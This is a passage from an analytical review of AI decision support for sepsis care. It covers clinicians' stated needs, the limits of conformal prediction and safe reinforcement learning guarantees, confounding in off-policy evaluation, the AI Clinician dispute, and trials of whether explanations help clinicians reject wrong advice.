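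These interview studies record what small groups of mostly volunteer clinicians say they want. None measured appropriate reliance, which requires an experiment in which some of the advice is wrong. Such statements can be poor predictions. Although 79% of the Emory respondents linked understanding to trust, an Australian study in the review by Mertz and colleagues found that explainability did not improve biochemistry staff's trust in decision support.

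The samples may also lean towards younger staff. *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* drew on interviews with 15 hospital clinicians, 13 of them aged 25 to 34. Some of the Australian and Thai participants thought younger clinicians accept AI more readily. If so, such a group might ask for less reassurance than their senior colleagues would.

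### Six kinds of need

The requests fall into six groups, and a statistical constraint or an explanation meets only some of them.

| Need | Statistical constraint | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of performance on similar patients | Supplies part of it | Doesn't supply it |
| Fit with clinical reasoning | Doesn't supply it | Supplies it if faithful to the model |
| Knowledge of the tool's limits | Supplies part of it | Supplies part of it |
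| Power to override | Doesn't supply it | Doesn't supply it |
| Time | Can save some by withholding weak advice | Usually takes some |
| Institutional backing | Doesn't supply it | Doesn't supply it |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, an Australian doctor said they would have to trust a tool sooner if it had always outperformed the clinicians in a hospital like their own. Physicians in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* wanted to judge software by its error rate, false positives and negative predictive value (the share of its all-clears that are correct). A statistical constraint can supply an error rate if the calibration patients resemble the doctor's own, but it can't show that patients do better when doctors use the tool.

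Clinicians who already use a tool may judge it differently. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 17 doctors, nurses and other clinicians at two American hospitals that were using CONCERN, a system that predicts deterioration from nurses' records. They mainly judged CONCERN by whether it matched their own impression of the patient. Nobody asked for an accuracy figure until the interviewer brought it up, though they then said it would help. Published studies would also have increased their trust, as would a colleague's story of a patient the system had helped save.

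The inputs to the CONCERN system include how often nurses write notes and record vital signs. In a study of the system, some nurses said they had changed or would change their record-keeping to make the score match their own view. Such changes would cause a distribution shift, so an error bound calculated from earlier records might no longer hold.

Explanations are the main way to show that a tool fits clinical reasoning, and clinicians can be demanding about this fit. One of the Danish psychologists complained that the explanation "doesn't tell the story why the item is important". Several of the HIV staff noted that homelessness and money problems strongly affect whether patients take their medicine. An explanation could show that a model leaves out housing, but someone would still have to add it to the model.

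Advice can satisfy a statistical constraint and still make little clinical sense. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal prediction sets for images of cervical cells with the sets of labels given by several experts. The conformal sets reliably contained the true class, but they often included unlikely ones too. A pathologist who repeatedly sees implausible options may stop reading the sets, even if their coverage is good.

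The Thai radiologists had all used AI for four years and read about 31 chest X-rays a day, and some had learned which findings the software often gets wrong. A constraint can give new users some of this knowledge by showing when the tool has no clear answer. A radiologist in the prostate cancer study complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know", but a conformal set with four diagnoses is roughly equivalent to "I don't know", and so is a Seldonian algorithm's output of No Solution Found.

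An explanation reveals other limits that an average error rate wouldn't, such as stale data. One of the HIV clinicians wanted to know when staff had last confirmed an entry about injection drug use, because nobody asks about it at every visit.

Clinicians' power to override a tool depends on the hospital's rules and the design of the screen. At Emory, ten of the 11 interviewees preferred an alert that left the order unchanged unless the clinician opted in, although the two versions also differed in other ways. One of the Danish psychologists had fewer ethical objections to a tool that could approve applicants for an interview but never reject them. That rule comes from an ethical judgement, not from data. But another psychologist pointed out that an unsuitable applicant might open up for an hour and then be turned away. A statistical constraint could complement the rule by limiting how many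 approved applicants turn out to be unsuitable.

Clinicians who are formally allowed to override a tool may still find it hard to do so in a team. An Australian junior doctor expected these tools to become "bargaining chips" between clinicians, because colleagues always trust figures in black and white over someone's intuition. A doctor who thinks a patient has too much fluid might then fail to persuade colleagues if the system recommends giving more. An explanation would help the doctor's case if it showed that the system had no record of the swelling in the patient's legs, but a 5% error rate would probably help the colleagues who want to follow the recommendation.

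Time was the top priority in the Emory survey, where 91% of respondents gave a high rating to tools that don't disrupt their work. Half of the Australian participants wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. But seven of the 11 Emory interviewees preferred a fuller alert, with reasons and a link to the evidence, over a short one. A tool could meet both preferences by showing a brief recommendation and keeping the detail one click away, as two of the other interviewees suggested.

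Clinicians need institutional backing, and technical design can do less to meet this need than any other. According to Mingels and Penders, Dutch clinicians left much of the responsibility for trust and accountability to institutions, yet reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors. *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice* describes a related fear of being personally liable for not acting quickly enough on a risk estimate. A more accurate estimate might increase this fear, because ignoring the estimate would be harder to justify.

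A hospital that adopts a harm limit of 5% could help by stating in advance that the hospital, not the individual doctor, is responsible for harm within that limit, since the limit doesn't specify who is responsible. Training is also up to the hospital. Of the 22 Emory respondents who had used AI, 12 named insufficient training as a barrier, and the same number named lack of trust.

### Asking about error bounds

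No study appears to have asked clinicians directly what they would want from a proven error bound or a prediction set, perhaps partly because designers have rarely involved them. *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, a review of the method's medical uses, found that most studies had little or no input from practising clinicians. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) suggests that doctors may find the idea of coverage familiar, but adds that there is no clear account of how prediction sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

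The closest evidence comes from *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (Lu, Lemay and colleagues, 2021), which reports interviews with four clinicians from one large hospital system about how software should present its predictions. Two suggested that in some situations it shouldn't show low-confidence predictions. A radiologist with 15 years' experience wanted labels such as "highly confident" or "uncertain" instead of percentages: "Don't overwhelm the radiologist with 83% or 87%." Lu and colleagues argue that prediction sets would suit doctors because they resemble a differential diagnosis, the list of possible conditions a doctor considers. That is a reasonable guess, but they don't report showing the four clinicians a prediction set.

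The radiologist's labels would be quick to read, but they could hide what a guarantee covers. Suppose designers use conformal sets with 95% coverage and label a result "highly confident" when its set contains only one diagnosis. Among 100 patients, about five sets will miss the right diagnosis. If 60 sets contain only one diagnosis and all five misses are among them, the "highly confident" label will be wrong about 8% of the time, even though the system as a whole still has 95% coverage.

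## What the guarantees promise for the patient at hand

A doctor who hears that a system's answers are right 90% of the time will probably assume it has a 90% chance of being right about her patient. That can be a mistake even if the proof behind the figure is sound. The 90% may be an average over hypothetical calibrations that the hospital never carried out, or over patients unlike hers, and it may describe the hospital as it was two years ago. For treatment advice, old records can also be misleading about what a different treatment would have done.

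### Calibrating once with a few cases

The guarantee of split conformal prediction holds for a calibration set of any size, so designers with little data might think that ten labelled cases are enough. Kladny and colleagues tested whether so few are enough in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, using images of colon tissue. They trained a model on 10,000 images to distinguish nine tissue types and set the coverage target at 90%. They then calibrated it many times, with sets of 10 to 200 images, and measured each calibration's coverage on other images.

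Average coverage was above 90%, as the theory predicts. But with only ten images in the calibration set, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%. This shortfall disappeared only when the sets reached 200 images.

A short calculation explains the 19%. With ten cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the score at position 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, rounded up to 10, which is the largest of the ten scores. Now imagine ranking all future patients by score and marking the point that 85% of them fall below. Coverage is under 85% only if the threshold lies below that point, and for this to happen all ten calibration scores must lie below it. Each has an 85% chance of doing so, and the chance that all ten do is:

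0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

This calculation doesn't depend on colon tissue or on the quality of the model, so a sepsis model calibrated on ten patients would also have an 11% chance of coverage below 80%. The guarantee refers only to the average coverage over all possible sets of ten, which is 10/11, or about 91%.

In practice, a hospital calibrates the model once and keeps the threshold for months. Average coverage would be the right figure if the hospital instead recalibrated on fresh cases before every prediction. If 100 hospitals each calibrated the same model on ten of their own patients, about 20 would have coverage below 85%, and none would know whether it was among them.

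More cases reduce the risk. With the 99 patients in the earlier example about sources of infection, the chance of coverage below 85% is about 6%, and with 200 patients it is about 1.5%. A hospital that wanted to be 95% sure of at least 89% coverage would need roughly 2,400 confirmed cases. Few hospitals could collect that many for an uncommon disease.

Designers can instead account for the risk of an unlucky calibration in the guarantee itself. Kladny and colleagues name several methods that largely escape their criticism, including one that produces "PAC confidence sets". The user chooses two numbers, for example coverage of at least 90%, with 95% confidence that this particular calibration achieves it. If the sample is too small, it can't support that claim. With 28 cases, even a threshold set at the largest score has a 5.2% chance of being too low for 90% coverage, so the designers would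 need at least 29 cases. Seldonian tests account for sample size in a similar way, which is why the insulin policy with 1,000 cases failed under Hoeffding's inequality. A hospital buying a conformal system should ask for a guarantee that specifies both coverage and confidence.

### Averages over unlike patients

Suppose the calibration set is so large that luck no longer matters. The sets could still have 95% coverage for nine tenths of patients and 45% for the rest:

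0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) gives a more extreme example, a disease that is easy to diagnose in 90% of cases and difficult in 10%. Prediction sets that contained the right answer in every easy case and in none of the difficult ones would meet a 90% coverage target, even though the difficult cases are where a doctor wants help.

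Kaur and colleagues examined where misses occurred in large image collections and found that coverage was worst when the model was confident and wrong. This follows from how the method works. If a sepsis model assigns a 95% probability to the lungs as the source of infection and only 2% to the urinary tract, the true source, the usual threshold will exclude the urinary tract. The doctor then sees only the lungs in the set, so the system appears most certain.

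Ideally, coverage would be 90% for every patient, given everything the system knows about her. Mathematicians have proved that no method can guarantee this in a useful way without assumptions about the data. A patient's exact combination of age, history and measurements may never have occurred before. Unless the designers assume that similar patients have similar diagnoses, the system cannot use earlier patients to narrow down this one's diagnosis, and it can guarantee coverage only by listing nearly every possible diagnosis.

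Group-wise calibration is a partial remedy. Designers divide the calibration patients into groups that don't overlap and compute a threshold for each. If the model does badly on transplant patients, that group gets a higher threshold and therefore larger sets. Coverage within the group is then at least 90%, averaged over possible calibrations.

However, dividing the patients makes every calibration set smaller. If ten of the 99 patients had received a transplant, the threshold for transplant patients would be the largest of ten scores, with the same 20% risk as before. With only eight such patients, the method would need the ninth-smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the prediction set would have to include every possible source of infection.

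Someone also has to choose the groups, and a group that nobody thought of gets no protection. An interpretable model could help improve the statistical guarantee, because a reader who saw that the model did not use transplant history would know to check transplant patients separately.

Even for a well-chosen group, the coverage rate is not the chance that a particular patient's set is right. A 75-year-old with kidney disease, for example, might belong to an age group with 93% coverage and a kidney disease group with 80%. Methods for overlapping groups exist, but according to Kaur and colleagues, one of them can be so conservative that its sets become very wide.

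Their method sorts cases by how likely the model is to be overconfident. It combines the model's stated confidence with a "trust score", which is the distance from the new case to the nearest training case with a different answer, divided by the distance to the nearest one with the predicted answer. Suppose the model is 92% sure that a patient's infection is in the lungs, but she is 2 units from the nearest past patient with a urinary infection and 4 units from the nearest one with a lung infection. Her trust score is 0.5, which suggests the model may be overconfident, so patients like her get a higher threshold. On photographs of skin conditions, the method improved coverage across skin types even though it had no labels for skin type. It can therefore help groups that nobody has recorded, although its coverage for them is only approximate.

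### When patients, equipment or practice change

All these versions still need new patients to be exchangeable with the calibration patients, and a change in the patient mix is enough to prevent that. If transplant patients are the group with 45% coverage, and a new unit raises their share from 10% to 30%, overall coverage falls from 90% to 80%, even though the model performs as well as before on each kind of patient. Group-wise calibration would protect against this, because coverage within a group doesn't depend on the group's size.

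The guarantee would not protect against new equipment. A laboratory analyser that reads lactate 10% higher than the old one changes the model's input for every group at once. A change in practice can also cause errors. If doctors used to order a lactate test only when they were worried and now order one for everybody, having a test no longer indicates that a patient is sick, and a model that relied on it will make mistakes.

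A treatment policy can also cause the shift that undermines it. Zhao points out that while a predictive model has to stay accurate for new patients, a policy has to do so for patients whose treatment it has already changed. If doctors follow its advice to start vasopressors early, the patients who reach a given state the next day will have been treated differently from those in the records. The further a policy departs from past practice, the more of it remains untested. Zhao therefore does not take success at one hospital as a guarantee of success at another, and recommends testing on later years and other sites. Randomly splitting the same records hides the drift because patients from the same wards and years end up in both the training and test sets.

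After a launch, a hospital can monitor some warning signs without waiting for confirmed diagnoses, such as a jump in lactate readings, more missing values, larger prediction sets, and changes in how often doctors override the advice. These checks would probably catch the new analyser within days, but they would miss a change in what the measurements mean if the values still looked normal.

To find out whether coverage itself has fallen, the hospital has to compare sets with confirmed answers. Suppose it investigates whenever it finds 16 or more misses in 100 cases. This check will give a false alarm about 4% of the time if true coverage is still 90%, and will catch a fall to 80% about 87% of the time. But a hospital with 1,000 sepsis patients a year, one in ten of them with a transplant, would need a year to collect 100 transplant patients. For vasopressor doses, the hospital can't do even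 this slow check. It can follow death rates, but those also change with the season, the staff and how sick the patients are.

### Past practice as a boundary

The frequent-action rule and the guardian are both based on the assumption that treatments close to past practice are safer than those far from it. This is surely right for extreme doses. When Yan and colleagues trained a policy with physiological limits but no guardian, its fluid doses changed about 76 times as much between consecutive steps as the clinicians' doses did. With the guardian, the average change was almost identical to the clinicians'.

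Staying close to past practice protects much less against common mistakes. Komorowski and colleagues built the AI Clinician because they thought current use of fluids and vasopressors was suboptimal and probably harmed some patients. If they are right, the records include that harmful treatment, and neither safeguard would exclude it where it is common.

Yan and colleagues argue that clinicians' individual decisions are mostly safe but their long-term strategies fall short. This may often be true of fluids, since each half-litre can be harmless while the total is not. But it is hard to accept as a general rule, because a doctor who misjudges a patient's condition can do serious harm with one order. Zhao concludes that the caution of conservative algorithms is evidence about their statistical behaviour, not "a certificate of clinical safety", and the same applies to the guardian.

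### The estimated fall in mortality

The policy from Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning had an estimated death rate of 1.38%, compared with 6.32% under the clinicians' care, a fall of 78%. No patient was treated under the policy, and the data came from MIMIC-III, the database of Boston intensive-care records that Komorowski and colleagues also used for training.

To estimate the death rate, Yan and colleagues started each simulation with the condition of a real patient from the test data and let the policy choose a treatment. A model then used similar past cases to predict the patient's condition four hours later, and this repeated for up to 20 steps. The death rate is the share of simulated patients who entered a "dead" state within those steps, which cover a little over three days, so later deaths don't count.

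The policy had also learned which treatments to give by training on a model of the same type. If that model wrongly predicts that patients recover after a certain dose, the policy learns to give that dose, and the evaluation then counts the predicted recoveries as successes.

A more basic difficulty is confounding, in which something that influenced the doctors' choice of treatment also influenced the outcome. The policy's description of a patient has 13 features, among them oxygen levels, urine output and age, but not blood pressure or lactate. Blood pressure is the main reason doctors start vasopressors. Imagine 200 patients who look identical to such a model, half of them with very low blood pressure and half with mildly low blood pressure:

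| Deaths | Very low pressure | Mildly low pressure | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor given | 24 of 80 (30%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| No vasopressor | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

The drug lowers the risk of death in both groups. But doctors mostly gave it to the sicker patients, so 25% of treated patients died and only 16% of untreated ones. A model without blood pressure data would therefore estimate that withholding the drug from everyone would result in a death rate of 16%. Since 41 of the 200 patients (20.5%) died under the doctors' care, this looks like a fall of more than a fifth. In reality, 40% of the sicker group and 10% of the other would die without the drug, and the death rate would rise to 25%.

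Ten times as many records would give the same wrong answer with a narrower margin of error. Adding blood pressure to the model would correct the error in this example, but doctors also act on things that nobody enters in the chart, such as cold, mottled skin. No method of off-policy evaluation can adjust for a reason that isn't in the data. Zhao recommends that designers ask how strong a hidden influence would have to be to reverse their result.

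The estimated 78% reduction in deaths can't be taken as evidence of lives saved, though this doesn't prove that the guarded policy is bad. The figure is also suspiciously large. Trials comparing less fluid with more have found no difference in deaths, so it would be extraordinary if adjusting fluids and vasopressors cut deaths by three quarters. The policy agreed with clinicians on 55% of decisions. Another guarded policy, which agreed with them on 91%, had an estimated death rate of 5.5%, much closer to the clinicians' own. Most of the apparent benefit therefore seems to come from decisions that differ from what doctors did, and the records are least informative about those decisions.

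The theorems behind the method don't make the estimate reliable. They don't strictly cover the policy that produced the 1.38%, because the tested guardian differs from the one in the proofs and the designers used a nearest-neighbour search to predict each patient's next state. Even if the theorems did cover that policy, they would limit only the errors that come from having too few records, not those from confounding.

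Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the guardian "sacrifices interpretability for statistical robustness" and that clinicians may trust it less as a result. A doctor might reasonably accept that trade-off, but so far the evidence for robustness comes from a simulation built on one hospital's records.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Off-policy evaluation was also central to a dispute about the AI Clinician. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out an odd result in the original paper. The system's designers had built 500 versions of their model and used each to score several policies. In most versions, a policy of giving no fluid and no vasopressor to anyone scored better than the doctors. Withholding both treatments would be disastrous for patients in septic shock, so the critics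 doubted the scoring.

The designers had used importance sampling, which depends on patients whose treatment matched the policy, and few patients match the policy at every step. If doctors chose the recommended combination 60% of the time, independently at each step, the chance of a match over 14 steps would be 0.6¹⁴, or about 0.08%. In a test set of 3,417 patients, about three would match at all 14 steps. In practice the matches aren't independent. A stable patient who needs no drugs will match a recommendation of "no drugs" at every step, so stable patients can dominate the score.

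Jeter and colleagues concluded that difficult cases hardly count toward the AI Clinician's score when its recommendations differ from what the doctors did. If a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score but hardly affects the score of a policy that would have treated the patient differently.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agree that the score of the no-drug policy reflects only the healthiest patients, because the method discards everyone who received a drug. They deny that the AI Clinician benefits in the same way. It recommends vasopressors more often than doctors gave them, and they argue that a strong bias towards untreated patients would have made it recommend no drugs most of the time. They also say that where the policy and the doctors differ, the records allow little inference about either. They call off-policy evaluation "a very difficult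 problem".

The reply explains the odd result, but it also weakens the case for the AI Clinician. The method that rated the AI Clinician better than doctors also gave a high score to the no-drug policy, which no doctor would consider, so a high score is weak evidence that a policy would help. The AI Clinician does behave differently from the no-drug policy, but that difference comes from what the program learned from its counts of past transitions and doesn't show that the method scored it fairly.

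Komorowski and colleagues also defend their model of how patients change. They simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' own policy, and the model predicted a death rate of 22.47%, against an actual rate of 22.5%. The match is close, but it only tests the model on the care that patients received. In the blood-pressure example, a model that ignored blood pressure would reproduce the doctors' death rate of 20.5% exactly and still be badly wrong about the effect of withholding the drug.

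The AI Clinician's designers have the stronger argument about an attempt to reproduce their work. Jeter and colleagues trained their own version on 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They described a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the usual target for hours while the program recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues object that this was a different model, trained on different patients, and that one chosen example proves little. They add that the patient's real doctors had tolerated a very low pressure for more than ten hours, probably because of some external factor. This explanation also illustrates the problem of confounding, because it involves a factor that shaped the treatment but isn't in the record.

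The two sides also disagreed about the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and return to normal with a vasopressor within one step. The summary of that step might then show normal pressure alongside a vasopressor, and the program could learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is coarse and describe it as an initial compromise with the available data.

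More recent evidence favours the critics on this point. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, studied intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. When a glucose reading and the insulin adjustment that followed it fell in the same time step, grouping the data into time steps made the adjustment appear to come first in more than 70% of cases. A program trained on such data may learn cause and effect in reverse.

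They then trained three algorithms on data from 30 virtual patients with diabetes. A simulator lets researchers compare a policy's estimated performance with its true performance, which is impossible with hospital records. Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician that generated the data. Off-policy evaluation on data grouped into steps of two or four hours predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, while predictions on data with the original timing were fairly accurate. The size of the effect may not carry over to sepsis, because the simulator is simpler than a real patient and its decisions came at random times instead of in response to deterioration. The experiment does show that a policy can pass a standard evaluation and still make patients worse off.

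### What each stage of testing shows

Only a study of patients can show whether a system helps them, and few systems have had one. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) reports a search for trials of every AI device the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a link to a registered prospective trial and 12 had posted results. Researchers had evaluated three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The search may have missed some studies, but even if it found only one in ten, the true figure would be about 30 devices, or 2%.

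The count covers AI devices of every kind. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning published between 2016 and 2026. Three tested their policies in a prospective trial with people, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied on old records alone.

Zhao arranges the evidence for such systems as a ladder with six rungs. Each rung depends on the ones below it and answers a question that they leave open. Applied to a sepsis system, the rungs look like this:

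| Rung | What it would show about a sepsis system |
|---|---|
| Formulation | Its states, doses, time steps and goal make clinical sense |
| Identification | The records contain enough comparable patients, and the doctors' reasons for treating them |
| Estimation | It appears to do better than doctors on old records, by several methods and with stated margins of error |
| Stress testing | It still appears better with a different goal, in subgroups, or with a plausible hidden influence |
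| Prospective evaluation | Patients do better when their doctors use it |
| Lifecycle monitoring | They continue to do better as patients and practice change |

The AI Clinician and Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning both have results on the third rung, but the dispute over time steps concerns the first rung and confounding concerns the second. Agreement among several estimation methods can't make up for a weakness on a lower rung. In the blood-pressure example, every method that lacked blood-pressure data would make the same mistake, so their agreement would look like confirmation.

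Statistically derived safety constraints mostly strengthen the third rung, and the guardian also helps with part of the second. None of them can support the fifth, because old records contain no data on doctors using the system.

Prospective evaluation can begin without risk to patients through a silent trial, in which the system produces recommendations that no clinician sees. A hospital would learn whether the measurements arrive on time and how often the system disagrees with the hospital's doctors, but not who was right. In a randomised trial, chance determines which patients' doctors see the advice, so unmeasured factors can't systematically favour either group. The measured effect also includes how doctors respond to the advice.

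The number of patients a trial needs depends on how large a benefit its designers expect. If deaths fell from 6.32% to 1.38%, a 78% reduction, a trial with fewer than 500 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting it. A more believable fall from 22.5%, the death rate in the AI Clinician's data, to 20% would require about 8,400 patients. Designers who believe an estimate as large as 78% could therefore test it with an unusually small trial.

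Even a successful trial would report only an average. If the system saved 25 lives in every 1,000 patients, some of its recommendations would still be harmful, and the trial would not show which ones. The doctor would have good reason to use the system, but would still have to decide whether to follow it for the patient in front of her.

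## Whether explanations or reliability figures help clinicians judge advice

A useful display would make clinicians less likely both to follow wrong advice and to reject correct advice. Many experiments measure other outcomes, such as whether clinicians like the display or how accurate they are on average. Average accuracy can rise even while clinicians get worse at spotting bad advice.

To see how, imagine that every patient needs one of two treatments, and that a tool recommends the right one in a share a of cases. A new display makes doctors follow right advice r percentage points more often and wrong advice w points more often. Their accuracy changes by:

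a × r − (1 − a) × w

Suppose the display is merely persuasive, so that clinicians follow right advice 15 percentage points more often and wrong advice 20 points more often. If the tool is right 80% of the time, accuracy rises by 12 − 4 = 8 points. If the tool is right half the time, accuracy falls by 2.5 points. Researchers who tested the display only with the better tool would report a success, even though the display increased agreement with wrong advice more than with right advice. The most informative experiments therefore include some wrong advice and report separately how clinicians responded to it.

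### Explanations of biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the larger tests of this kind. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states judged whether each patient in nine cases of acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist. Some predictions came from an ordinary model and some from a systematically biased one.

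According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the trial (2023), clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with the ordinary model and its explanations than without AI. With the biased model they were 11.3 points less accurate, and the explanations did not mitigate the harm.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations shown to clinicians in the trial revealed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Defenders of interpretability hope readers will catch this sort of fault, as researchers caught the rule that asthma protects against pneumonia. But those researchers were inspecting a model, whereas the clinicians had to notice the fault while making a diagnosis. Explanations may be more useful to someone who reviews a system before a hospital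 adopts it, although the trial didn't test this.

### The wider evidence on explanations

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice, each with at least 30 participants. The search ended in May 2025. Thirteen of the studies measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, had no clear effect in six (including the trial by Jabbour and colleagues) and worsened it in two. Wrong advice had a more consistent effect, lowering performance in nine of the ten studies that tested it.

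Two of the five studies that found an improvement, by Senoner and colleagues and by Prinster and colleagues, also found that explanations made clinicians do worse when the advice was wrong. The overall gain presumably depended on how often the tool was right, as it does in the formula above. Jacobs and colleagues found the same harm when wrong advice was explained in a study of antidepressant selection, which is closer to the sepsis problem because it concerns a treatment.

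Two other studies in the review found the opposite, that explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in the tool. Designers would hope for this, but clinicians who trust a tool less may still follow its advice. Two studies found experts less likely than others to follow wrong advice, but in another study, the experts who found the explanations useful did worse.

Counting studies in this way gives a trial with 30 participants the same weight as one with several hundred, and some of the six studies that found no effect may have been too small to detect one. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), another review, describes a typical example. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when the researchers added a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction.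 The last increase was not statistically significant, so the map may have helped slightly or not at all.

Most of this research concerns diagnosis. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 36 involved diagnostic tasks, 29 used images or video, and only three concerned prescribing drugs.

### Explanations of sepsis treatment

Diprose, Buist and colleagues (2020) found in *Physician understanding, explainability, and trust in a hypothetical machine learning risk calculator* that physicians preferred explained outputs, but the method of explanation did not change what they intended to do. The calculator was hypothetical and the researchers recorded only intentions, so the study can't show how physicians would treat wrong advice.

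*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* found a similar gap between opinion and action in sepsis. Its 24 intensive-care clinicians chose treatments for four real patients from old records, the first without AI. For the other three, they saw output from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. The second case came with a written recommendation, the third with a recommendation and a chart of the measurements that had determined the patient's state, and the fourth with a chart that ranked five possible treatments and showed how often doctors had given each one to similar patients.

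The clinicians rated the tool 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the chart of measurements than with text alone, and reported more confidence. But they did not agree with its recommendations more often. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so growing familiarity with the tool might explain some of the higher ratings. The study also had only 24 decisions for each display, so it could have missed a moderate change in agreement.

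The clinicians' think-aloud comments suggest that agreement with the tool is too crude a measure. Some ignored the tool in every case and some accepted at least part of its advice every time, but others adapted its advice, for instance by weighing the fluid and vasopressor recommendations separately and adjusting one. An explanation could change which part a doctor accepts without changing how often she accepts the whole recommendation.

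Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured the doses of fluid and vasopressor that 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed for 16 patients each. For some patients, the doctors saw only the case. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's suggested doses, or those doses with a ranking of the most influential inputs.

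The AI's suggestion alone shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres per hour from what doctors prescribed unaided, compared with 85 when it came with an explanation. For vasopressors, the average shift was the same with and without an explanation. Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and their ratings did not predict how closely they followed explained advice.

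Nagendran and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The dose alone may have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion, or the explanation may have been too basic. Some participants complained that the listed variables were physiologically implausible. If that is why they discounted the explanations, designers face a problem, because accurate explanations of a model that uses patterns doctors have missed will sometimes look wrong to them.

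The experiment shows how much the advice influenced doctors, but not whether the influence was good. Nobody knew the right dose for these patients, so a shift of 90 millilitres towards a harmful dose would have looked the same as a shift towards a helpful one.

Later experiments partly solved this problem by using advice that specialists could recognise as dangerous. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) describes a simulation in which physicians examined a mannequin, reviewed the patient's data and prescribed for the next hour at the request of an actor playing the nurse. In a pilot, critical-care doctors agreed with the designers' ratings of advice as safe or unsafe 93% of the time, which suggests that specialists can agree that some doses are unsafe even when they disagree about the best one.

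In a related simulation, physicians changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). According to Jackson and colleagues, they agreed with the unsafe recommendations less often than with the safe ones. Physicians whose own first dose was far from the average were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice, so a hospital couldn't identify those at risk by looking for unusual prescribers.

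This is encouraging, but obviously unsafe advice is the easiest kind to reject. The doctor with the fluid-overloaded patient has a harder judgment to make, because a recommendation for another half-litre of fluid would be sensible for many patients with similar charts.

### Reasoning written by language models

The explanations in these sepsis studies were mostly charts and rankings. A large language model can generate explanations in full sentences, which are easier to read and may also be more persuasive.

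Orson Xu of Columbia University and colleagues tested whether explanations help people judge an AI's advice about skin disease, in a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. According to TechFeed, 623 lay people were asked to tell melanomas from moles, while 153 primary care physicians chose among four other skin conditions. The simplest display gave the AI's prediction with a confidence score. Other displays added an explanation, such as a paragraph from a language model.

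For the lay participants, the written explanation worked like the persuasive display described above. When the AI was right, the explanation improved their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the prediction alone did, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanation and by 14.6% with the prediction alone.

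MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that incorrect assistance did not mislead the physicians, while Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the effect fades sharply, "though not completely", with clinical training. The physicians' accuracy improved by 17.7% with written explanations and by 25.8% with the simple display. The difference was not statistically significant, but the explanations did bring the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. That could be valuable in a hospital, where an unsure doctor can ask a colleague, but the participants could not do so.

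The difference between lay people and physicians is hard to interpret because the two groups did different tasks. Training probably explains much of it, but choosing among four conditions might also make people think harder about the advice than choosing between two.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reported a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked unaided. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis without an explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

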